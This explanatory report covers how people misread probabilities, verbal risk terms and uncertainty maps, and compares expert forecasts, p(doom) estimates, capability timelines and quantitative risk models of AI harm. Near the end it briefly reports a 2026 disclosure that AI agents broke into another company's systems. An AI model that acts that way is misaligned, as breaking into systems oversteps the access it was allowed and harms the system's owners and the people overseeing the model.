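Misreading the window can also lead to bad decisions. Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked scientists and non-scientists whether to evacuate a hypothetical town threatened by a volcano. In one pair of scenarios, more of them chose to evacuate when an eruption was less likely, because many did not understand how the probability and the window were related. A 40% chance of an eruption within a week, for instance, looks more alarming than a 20% chance within a day, but at a constant rate it is only about 7% a day.

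### Thirty per cent of what?

People can take a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" to mean that it will rain over 30% of the area, for 30% of the day, or on 30% of days like tomorrow (Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2005, cited in Doyle and colleagues, 2011). Forecasters mean the last of these. The phrase leaves out the reference class, which is the group of cases that a probability refers to, so readers can interpret the same number differently.

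Natural frequencies avoid this by counting cases. Instead of giving a 0.5% chance of a great earthquake this week, an agency could say that about five of every 1,000 weeks like this one will bring one. Demichelis and Ongaro (2024), in *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty*, review the evidence that people reason better with such counts than with percentages. Counts help mainly because they make the base rate, or how common the event is to begin with, easier to see.

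Demichelis and Ongaro's own example shows how easy it is to make mistakes with percentages. Of every 1,000 people who follow some hygiene advice, 13 catch a disease, compared with 16 of every 1,000 who ignore it. They convert these counts into 1.33% and 1.66%, and give the difference as 0.033%. The correct figures are 1.3%, 1.6% and 0.3 percentage points, so the published difference is about a tenth of what it should be. This mistake is much harder to make with counts.

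Natural frequencies work well for rain because there are many days like tomorrow. There is only one Los Angeles, so a reader told "60 out of 100 regions with this hazard" has to imagine 99 others. For a major harm from AI by 2050, even an imaginary set of similar cases is hard to describe. A forecaster can still use past forecasts as the reference class and say how often events given a 60% chance have happened. This helps only if the forecaster has a record on similar questions.

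### Words and numbers

Words such as "likely" leave even more room for disagreement. In a 1988 experiment by Brun and Teigen, which Doyle and colleagues cite, people translated "likely" as 67% on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so one reader might take it as 51% and another as 83%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. For example, a "slight chance" of cancer sounds more probable to them than a "slight chance" of a sprained ankle.

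The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve this problem by assigning each probability term a numerical range. In a 2011 survey, Doyle and colleagues asked respondents for their best numerical estimate of what each term meant, then compared the estimates with the ranges in the IPCC's 2001 report.

| Term | IPCC range | Best estimates within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | Below 1% | 7% |
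| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 64% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 71% |
| Medium likelihood | 33–66% | 87% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 64% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 31% |
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | 5% |

Agreement was lowest at the two ends of the scale, and scientists did little better there than anyone else. This is a problem for earthquake agencies, because most short-term earthquake probabilities are below 1%. An official who calls a 0.1% chance "extremely unlikely" is following the IPCC's scale, but about 93% of these respondents would have taken that phrase to mean a higher probability than the scale allows. The survey may exaggerate the problem, since respondents answered with a slider, which makes it hard to enter a very small number.

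Budescu and colleagues (2009) found similarly poor agreement with the terms in the IPCC's 2007 report. They recommended printing a numerical range beside each word and matching the width of the range to the real uncertainty about the event. Doyle and colleagues also favour giving both words and numbers, because people find it hard to set aside what a word normally means to them, even when a report defines it. They note that their survey tested only how people turn words into numbers, not numbers into words.

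Choosing words or numbers also affects what people do. In the evacuation scenarios, fewer people chose to evacuate when Doyle and colleagues described the probability in words than when they gave an equivalent number. The gap was larger among scientists, perhaps because they are more used to numerical probabilities and regard them as more certain. Emergency managers who are told "likely" and scientists who see the equivalent number could therefore disagree about whether to evacuate while believing they have the same information.

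Wording can also direct the reader's attention towards or away from an event. "Unlikely" draws attention to the chance that it won't happen, while "a small chance" draws attention to the chance that it will. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on six experiments with negative phrases. At L'Aquila, "unlikely" was a defensible description of the danger, but it may have been a poor word to use with residents deciding where to sleep.

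Specialists have given conflicting advice about using numbers. A subcommittee of the international volcanologists' association recommended using probabilities to make verbal assessments more precise. Other guidelines for volcanic crises recommend using percentages "carefully and sparingly", because non-scientists respond better to plain statements. Researchers at the Montserrat Volcano Observatory in the Caribbean found that probabilities had complicated communication there, because people neither explained them well nor understood them. Explaining the numbers better is a stronger response to that problem than replacing them with words, which people interpret just as inconsistently.

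### Very small probabilities

Earthquake forecasters have a particular problem communicating risk, because a tiny probability can increase greatly and still be tiny. Savadori, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) tested how people respond to such figures in *Communicating Seismic Risk Information*. They asked 562 UK adults to imagine a message from a trusted government agency giving their chance of experiencing a very strong earthquake in the next seven days as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Half also saw the chances of more familiar dangers, including food poisoning and drowning, which ranged from 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000.

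Participants rated their worry and sense of risk on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.14 for 1 in 10,000 and 4.22 for 1 in 100, so a hundredfold increase in probability raised the average by only about one point. People distinguished all three risk levels when they were given the comparisons, but without them did not see 1 in 100 as significantly riskier than 1 in 1,000. The comparisons did not raise average worry, and most people who saw them thought the agency was simply trying to inform them.

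But the effect was small, and the comparisons did not change how many precautions people said they would take. About 91% of participants had never experienced an earthquake. The comparisons might help people in L'Aquila or Wellington less, because they already have something to compare the risk with.

Savadori and colleagues compared the earthquake with other dangers, but not with the chance of an earthquake in an ordinary week, which is the comparison that matters most in an advisory. In ICEF's example, where the probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, an agency could announce "100 times the usual chance" or "a 1% chance". Risk communicators usually prefer the absolute figure because it doesn't hide the base rate. Demichelis and Ongaro argue that this advice might have to be reversed for rare disasters. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, but ignore those below some threshold.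 If 1% is below a reader's threshold, the reader will react only to the relative figure.

A forecast that includes both the relative and the absolute figure gives residents a reason to pay attention and prepares them for the likely outcome that nothing happens that week. An example is "About 100 times the usual chance, but still only about 1 in 100".

The unit of time also affects how people react to a risk. They feel a risk more strongly when it is stated per day than per year, but they also react more strongly to large numbers. "Ten people will have a car accident in a day" and "3,650 people will have a car accident in a year" describe the same rate, and the evidence that Demichelis and Ongaro cite suggests that the larger number usually has more effect. This pattern may not hold beyond a human lifetime, since people find a risk spread over 500 years less relevant than one spread over 50.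 Forecasters can therefore make the same hazard look more or less worrying by changing the unit of time, and readers should be suspicious of a forecast given in only one format.

Readers who understand the risk may still not act on it, because they have more pressing worries, think that preparing is the government's job, or do not know what to do. Clearer wording does not address these obstacles, but adding practical advice to the forecast can help readers who do not know what to do.

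### Showing uncertainty on a map

Aftershock maps usually show how many aftershocks to expect in each place, but not how uncertain that number is. In *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps*, Schneider, McDowell and colleagues (2022) tested ways to add the uncertainty, using 884 participants from California, Oregon and Washington. One group saw only the forecast map. A second also saw a separate map of the uncertainty. A third saw a single map on which the colours faded where the forecast was less certain. A fourth saw two maps, one showing the lowest number of aftershocks reasonably likely and the other showing the highest.

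Participants then chose which of two marked places would have more aftershocks in the coming week. In the most revealing trials, both places had the same low forecast, but one forecast was much more uncertain. The place with the more uncertain forecast was the correct answer. Aftershocks can set off further aftershocks, so the actual number can be far above a low forecast but not far below it.

| What participants saw | Chose the uncertain place when both forecasts were low |
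|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% |
| Separate uncertainty map | 27% |
| Faded colours | 14% |
| Lowest and highest likely numbers | 88% |

People read the level of uncertainty most accurately from the separate map, getting it right about 95% of the time, but they still tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it. All of the participants had correctly answered a question about what high uncertainty meant before they started. Many seem to have taken "uncertain" to mean a poor forecast and avoided the place it described. Colour may have contributed, since people tend to read darker colours as "more", and uncertain places were paler on the maps that misled people.

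Schneider and colleagues concluded that maps of the lowest and highest numbers were the best way to warn of unpleasant surprises. These maps were clearly better than the other two ways of showing uncertainty, but in these low-forecast trials they were not significantly better than showing no uncertainty at all. People who saw only the forecast could not have known which place was more uncertain, so they must have relied on something else, such as how close each place was to a busier area. The safest conclusion is that showing a range did no harm, while using a label or a faded colour did a great deal of harm.

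The researchers based these trials on interviews with five US emergency managers, but tested the maps only on the public. For *Meet the people where they are* (2025), researchers held workshops in El Salvador, Mexico and the United States with professionals who might use such maps, including emergency managers, engineers and infrastructure operators. Participants in every profession and country commonly asked for maps of shaking, but their needs varied more by profession than by country. The workshops recorded what participants wanted, which may differ from what they would interpret correctly.

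### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Agencies may hesitate to mention uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. In the reviews that Doyle and colleagues cited in 2011, some studies suggested that mentioning uncertainty made a source more credible, while others suggested that it made the source less credible or gave people an excuse to do nothing.

How a forecast expresses uncertainty may matter more than the fact that it admits it. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments by van der Bles and colleagues in which verbal labels could make information seem less reliable than numerical ranges did. People can see from a range how wrong the estimate might be, but have to guess if they read only that "there is some uncertainty." In LeClerc's salting experiment, students likewise trusted the advice slightly more when they could also see the probability of freezing. But a student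 who loses a few dollars has much less reason to feel betrayed than a family that stayed indoors in L'Aquila.

### Stating the strength of knowledge

A range does not explain why the forecaster is uncertain. In the earlier dice example, two observers gave a six a one-in-three chance, but only the first knew how the die behaved. The risk scientist Terje Aven and others propose stating each probability with the strength of the knowledge behind it. The first observer would report "one in three, based on strong knowledge" and the second "one in three, based on weak knowledge".

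*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this would work for AI. The assessor first gives a probability or a range. If the chance that a model produces inaccurate information is between 25% and 50%, the assessor can say that this is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than getting heads in one toss. The assessor then describes the data, methods and main assumptions behind the range, and classifies the knowledge as strong, moderate or weak.

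"Weak" describes the available knowledge, not the quality of the assessor's work. A careful assessment based on scarce data can be better than a careless one based on plentiful data. The label helps a decision-maker judge whether it might be worthwhile to gather more evidence before deciding. For the Nankai Trough, a mayor could have learned from such a statement that the two ranges differed because scientists disagreed about the model, which would have been more useful than two sets of percentages.

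Current AI evaluations fall far short of this standard. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time, the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to address this, but have not yet tested whether it helps its intended users.

They also report some agreement among risk scientists that a strength-of-knowledge statement makes a probability more informative and trustworthy. But if people take "high uncertainty" on the aftershock maps to mean fewer aftershocks, they may also take "weak knowledge" to mean a small danger, or decide that they can ignore the forecast. The statement should therefore explain that when knowledge is weak, the true risk could be higher or lower than the stated probability. The label and this explanation both need testing on readers before agencies rely on them.

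### What this means for wording

| Wording | Strength of the evidence | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Give the probability for a short period beside the long-term one | Moderate. Several studies found that people misjudge windows, but an anchor did not fix this for a one-year forecast | Scientists, emergency officials and the public |
| Say what the number counts, such as "weeks like this one" | Strong for reasoning in general, weaker for very rare events | Mostly people outside hazard agencies |
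| Print the number beside the word | Strong that words alone mislead, weaker that adding the number solves the problem | Scientists and officials, for the words alone |
| Compare a small probability with familiar risks | Limited. One experiment found a small effect on perception and none on intentions | UK public |
| Give both the increase over the usual chance and the resulting probability | Mostly argument | No direct test of the combined wording |
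| Give the low and high ends of a range instead of calling the forecast "uncertain" | Moderate. One large experiment, using maps | US public |
| State the strength of knowledge and the reasons for it | A proposal | Wilson and colleagues' card has not been tested on users |

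## What do the main forecasts of AI risk claim?

Most of USGS's long-term earthquake forecasts give the probability of an earthquake of a given magnitude in a given region over a period of years. AI forecasts vary much more. Some give the probability of a defined harm, others estimate when AI will acquire a certain ability, and others estimate the yearly cost of one kind of attack under stated assumptions. A few are narratives of the coming years that give no probability. The next section considers whether the numbers are sound.

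### Expert panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions about AI every month. The survey of May and June 2026 was its ninth wave.

In the survey's most extreme question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. It posed the question for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

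In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, the institute had asked about a catastrophe of the same size. The medians in the first two rows below come from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute.

| Forecasters | Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
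| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row applies only if progress is rapid. To get a probability without that condition, a reader also needs to know how likely rapid progress is. A reader who gave rapid progress a 25% chance, treated the slow scenario as the only alternative and accepted both medians would get 4%.

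The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Neither ratio measures how much danger a deliberate slowdown would remove, because a world with rapid progress might differ from one with slow progress in other ways. The institute claims only to have partially identified the added risk.

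Experts do not seem to have become less worried since 2022, even though 10% is lower than 12%. The 12% figure from 2022 comes from only 30 AI experts and is unconditional, so the two figures are answers to different questions. No one can yet check the 2022 forecasts for 2050 and 2100, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. According to Hadshar, those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of AI risk, but it is not known whether they are also better at forecasting the distant future.

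LEAP also asked about catastrophes of this size from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Some experts gave AI a high share because they thought it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. The share therefore depends partly on what a forecaster counts as an AI catastrophe, and it could rise even if the total risk did not.

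The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 of a much smaller event, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts and superforecasters also estimated when it would happen, if it happened at all, and both groups gave a 25% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Because these figures assume the event happens, the experts' overall probability is about 16% by 2031 and about 31%, or half of 62%, by 2035. A headline announcing "even odds of an AI disaster by 2035" would therefore be wrong. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but the results are close to those from a constant rate of 4% a year, so the experts' answers do not imply that such an event is about to happen.

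Forecasters most often expected harm from AI to come through errors it introduces into critical infrastructure, or through cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon. A single probability covers all of these, so a hospital or an airline cannot use it to decide which one to prepare for.

The survey's cybercrime question asked for an amount of money instead of the probability of an event. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022.

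| Median expert forecast of losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031. The median forecast of $70 billion implies growth of about 22% a year from 2025, slower than the rate of about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The slow scenario implies growth of about 14% a year.

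This kind of forecast does not refer to any particular incident. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single large events, while cybercrime causes harm through many scattered ones. Losses could therefore double without any single attack being large enough to prompt a warning.

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on small details of a definition. In one survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released them.

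### Personal estimates and p(doom)

People who work on AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The answer is usually a personal judgement, often given in conversation as just a percentage. It becomes a forecast only when the speaker says what would count as doom and by what date.

Three well-known estimates of AI risk cover different outcomes and periods, which the percentages alone don't show. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by about 2120. He defined this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without everyone dying. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Both are personal estimates, whereas Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed conference participants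 and reported in 2008 a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100.

Carlsmith's and Sandberg and Bostrom's figures would both shrink to "5%" in conversation. So would two of the medians from the expert panels:

| Estimate of 5% | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Superintelligent AI kills a billion people | 2100 | None |
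| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years | 2050 | None |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years | 2050 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |

Carlsmith broke his forecast into steps, so readers can see how the probability depends on which event is being forecast. He gave a 65% chance that it would become feasible by 2070 to build AI systems capable of strategic planning. If it did, he gave an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build and deploy them, and then a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive. Given all that, he gave a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power in ways that caused, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%. His estimate for an existential catastrophe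 is lower, at 5%, because that requires more to go wrong. Both figures come from the same argument, and either could be quoted as his p(doom).

The event and the period can also determine how far people seem to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts from 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The institute also asked whether AI would have severe negative effects within the next thousand years, which could mean extinction, a major decline in population or very low wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, so a reader who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that the sceptics considered AI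 harmless.

Some versions of doom are hard to define. Josh Rosenberg of the institute explained in a forum reply, collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, that the team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but struggled to find a satisfactory test for whether a dystopia was "unrecoverable" or humanity had lost its long-term potential. Without such a test, two people could agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether doom had occurred.

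### Capability timelines

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do something. The best-known are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a LEAP survey from spring 2026. The survey set a demanding standard, under which AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

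Those years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it existed. Half of that 80% falls by 2050, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by that year. Their overall probability would not reach 50% until later, so "Experts expect AGI in 2050" makes them sound more confident than they were.

Forecasters themselves can get such details wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its post *Introducing LEAP* and its report after a reader pointed out that it had misdescribed the results of one question, according to comments on the post. The question asked people to predict how others would judge AI's progress.

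How an AI ability is defined can shift its forecast date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that AI models largely drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared two results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires that engineers build the machines and that companies deploy them. Framing a question differently, with the same definition, could also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

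These dates are not direct forecasts of harm. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster estimated 1% and the median expert 6%, up from 0.225% and 2% without the assumption. Even with the assumption, most participants thought extinction very unlikely.

Capability timelines can still help planners decide how soon they need safeguards. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose observable milestones that would prompt them to review their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help. Reaching such a milestone would be a reason to reassess the danger, but would not show that an attack or accident was coming.

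### Quantitative risk models

Risk models are meant to fill in the steps between what AI can do and the harm that follows. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method developed at the research organisation SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

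The modeller first chooses a scenario with a particular attacker, target and method. In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal gang of about ten people attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in software connected to the internet, steals the firm's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

The second step is to break the scenario into four factors, and the third is to estimate each of them for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help:

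- **Number of gangs.** Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks. They assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those targeted firms like these, and that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data. About 29% of ransomware attackers get in through a software flaw, which leaves roughly 10 gangs. The plausible range is from 1 to 40.
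- **Attempts per gang each year.** The time an attack takes suggested 150, the record of successful attacks suggested 350, and the income a gang would need suggested 400. They chose 200, giving the most weight to the first figure.
- **Chance of success.** They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated the chance of completing each step if the previous ones had worked. Collecting the data has a 90% chance, for instance, and the final encryption 80%. Multiplying all the steps gives 6.4%. Nine steps with a 74% chance each would give about the same result, so attackers can be good at every step and still usually fail.
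- **Damage per successful attack.** About 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million.

The expected loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. About 128 successful attacks are expected a year, so at least one is practically certain, and the total damage matters rather than the probability of an incident. That total is very uncertain. The low estimates for the number of gangs and attempts would reduce it to about $4 million and the high ones would increase it to about $1 billion, although both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

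The fourth step is to choose a measure of AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For the fifth step, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor, supposing that a particular test was the hardest the attackers' AI could pass. The experts gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the low and high values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

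In the final step, a computer picks a value for each factor from the range one expert considered plausible, then multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, using different experts' ranges, to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

Nine human experts worked only on the ransomware case. For the other eight cases, Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five cybersecurity specialists. They also did this for the ransomware case, based on the abilities of the best AI systems of October 2025. The simulated specialists' answers gave losses from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, with a most likely value of $103 million.

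The $103 million estimate isn't directly comparable to the $102 million baseline, so the small gap between them doesn't mean AI has little effect. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The human experts also expected AI to increase losses far more than the simulated experts did.

The model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not adapt. It covers only one year, so it is not a long-term forecast. Murray and colleagues suggest using the results for comparisons, such as which part of an attack AI helps most. They say readers should not interpret the results as a forecast or prediction of real risk levels.

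Breaking a risk into steps may also make the overall estimate less accurate. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that asking cybersecurity experts directly about the final outcome would probably give better estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed model will miss some routes that an expert might have allowed for implicitly. However, a defender cannot tell from a direct estimate which step to block, and two experts cannot tell exactly where they disagree.

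GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines a risk model with a pilot survey that asked how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI capable of helping moderately skilled attackers develop elite hacking tools was widely available. Because the increase depends on that assumption, anyone repeating it should state both the assumption and the starting probability.

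### Scenarios

A scenario describes one path that events could take, with or without an estimate of how likely it is. The slow and rapid worlds in the LEAP survey are short scenarios, while *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a long narrative with dates.

Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios to military planning. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because it would be serious and a response would be hard to improvise. A government can likewise use an AI scenario to discover that nobody has the authority to act or that two agencies are relying on the same staff, even if the scenario's events never happen.

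Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. If each of a story's five steps has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance. An author can think each step more likely than not and still expect the story as a whole to be wrong.

### What each type can be used for

Most of these types can guide planning, but none could trigger a warning by itself.

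| Type | Can it guide planning? | Could it trigger a warning? | Misreading it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel forecast of harm | Yes, for comparing risks and deciding on lasting safeguards | No, because it covers years or decades and does not identify an incident | Dropping the condition, or treating the median as a consensus |
| p(doom) | Only if the event and period are clear | No | Comparing two people's numbers as if they referred to the same event |
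| Capability timeline | Yes, for deciding how soon safeguards are needed | Not by itself, although the arrival of a dangerous ability could justify an advisory | Taking the date an ability arrives as the date of a disaster |
| Quantitative risk model | Yes, for finding the steps where defences would help most | Not by itself, although evidence that attacks are increasing could justify an advisory | Taking a loss calculated under assumptions as a forecast of actual losses |
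| Scenario | Yes, for rehearsing responses and finding gaps | No, although events that resemble it could prompt a review | Treating the story and its dates as a prediction |

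## How far do the methods of natural hazard forecasting apply to AI?

The 30-year earthquake forecast for Los Angeles is based on a record of past earthquakes, and the faults behave much as they did a century ago. Forecasts of AI risk are based on little historical data and concern a technology that changes every year. They may also influence the people whose decisions affect how dangerous AI becomes, whereas an earthquake forecast has no effect on the faults.

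### A record with no catastrophes in it

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so forecasters can't estimate the rate of AI catastrophes by counting past cases. They can count catastrophes of other kinds. Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Frequency fell roughly in proportion to the death toll, so he estimated the rate for events that kill 10% at about 0.2% a year.

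A constant rate of 0.2% a year gives a 14% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. The median LEAP expert gave a similar figure, 15% for all causes if AI progress is rapid, but only about 5 of those percentage points came from causes other than AI. The experts therefore seem to think that wars, famines and epidemics will kill on this scale much less often than they used to. Steinhardt's data partly support this view, because catastrophes have been much rarer since about 1960.

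The historical rate does not show how much AI adds to the risk. All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics, and Steinhardt found that technology had not directly caused most human catastrophes. He concluded that a technology's mere existence is a poor reason to estimate a risk far above the historical rate, since people have invented many technologies without a catastrophe of this kind. But he also noted that AI shares some features with past causes. It can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and AI systems can coordinate, as armies do. These similarities are a reason for concern, but they are not enough to calculate a probability.

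Large earthquakes are rare, so seismologists estimate how often they occur by extrapolating from small ones. The available AI records are a poor basis for this kind of extrapolation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) graded incidents involving automated vehicles by severity and found that 96% were negligible or minor. Only three were graded "substantial" and none "severe", although the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes of 2016 and 2018 should have been graded severe. With fatal crashes graded too low, the data can't show how quickly incidents become rarer as they become more serious. The number of incidents levelled off, and there was only weak evidence that the severity-weighted total rose.

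Even a complete catalogue of AI incidents might not be enough to forecast an AI catastrophe. Small and large earthquakes both come from slipping faults, so records of small ones can help forecast large ones. Nobody has shown that a car crash involving AI and a takeover by AI share a cause in this way.

### A rate that may change within the forecast period

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening within ten years. By the constant-rate formula, this corresponds to about 0.051 expected events over the decade. If the rate is constant, each year has a tenth of that, so the chance in the first year is about 0.5%. If the rate doubles every year, the expected events are divided among the years in proportion to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which add up to 1,023. The first year's chance is then 0.051 divided by 1,023, or about 0.005%.

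The rate could also fall, for example if the danger is greatest before defenders have adapted. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe in each year, given that none has happened before that year.

| Illustrative chance of a catastrophe | Constant rate | Rate doubles yearly | Rate halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.5% | 0.005% | 2.5% |
| Year 5 | 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.16% |
| Year 10 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.005% |
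| Years 1 to 10 together | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Years 11 to 20 together | 5% | Almost 100% | 0.005% |

A headline of "5% in ten years" would be correct for all three columns, so readers can't work out a yearly figure from it without assuming how the rate changes. A government deciding whether it has time to write new rules would want to know which column applies.

Five years without an event would be only weak evidence on whether the rate is constant or doubles every year, since the probability of such a period is 97.5% in the first case and 99.8% in the second. Yet the chance of an event in the remaining five years would be about 2.5% if the rate is constant and 4.9% if it doubles.

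Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving probabilities for several deadlines. The LEAP medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 in the rapid scenario imply a risk of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards, far from a yearly doubling. Medians for each deadline are only a rough guide to any one expert's view, but they are much better than a single figure for 2100.

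USGS could leave its Bay Area earthquake probability unchanged for twelve years and then move it by two percentage points, but an AI risk forecast left alone for that long would probably describe technology no longer in use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models are snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence. Attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, so a snapshot might not stay accurate for even a year. The participants generally agreed that modellers should update when the evidence changes, for instance after the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on fixed dates.

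### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a panel forecasts a 20% chance of a major AI-enabled attack on a power grid within five years. Utilities respond by strengthening their defences, which lowers the chance to 4%. Most likely no attack happens, and critics accuse the panel of exaggerating. If 100 such forecasts each prompted the same response, about four attacks would follow instead of 20. The forecasters would score badly on a reliability test, even though every forecast was right when they published it.

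Precautions taken in response to an AI risk forecast may prevent the event that would have tested the forecast. Earthquake forecasts also change behaviour, but strengthening a city's buildings reduces deaths without affecting whether an earthquake occurs, so seismologists can still check the forecast against the shaking.

Forecasts can also increase risk. A reassuring forecast might lead a developer to relax its safeguards, and a forecast that very powerful AI is near might attract investment that brings it nearer. Warnings and incidents seem to influence what the industry says. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for slower development, as The Indian Express reported in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned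 from Anthropic, wrote that such events had made agreements between US laboratories on the pace of development more viable, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). If the laboratories do slow down, forecasts made in June, before the disclosure, may look too high because of the slowdown rather than any lack of skill in the forecasters.

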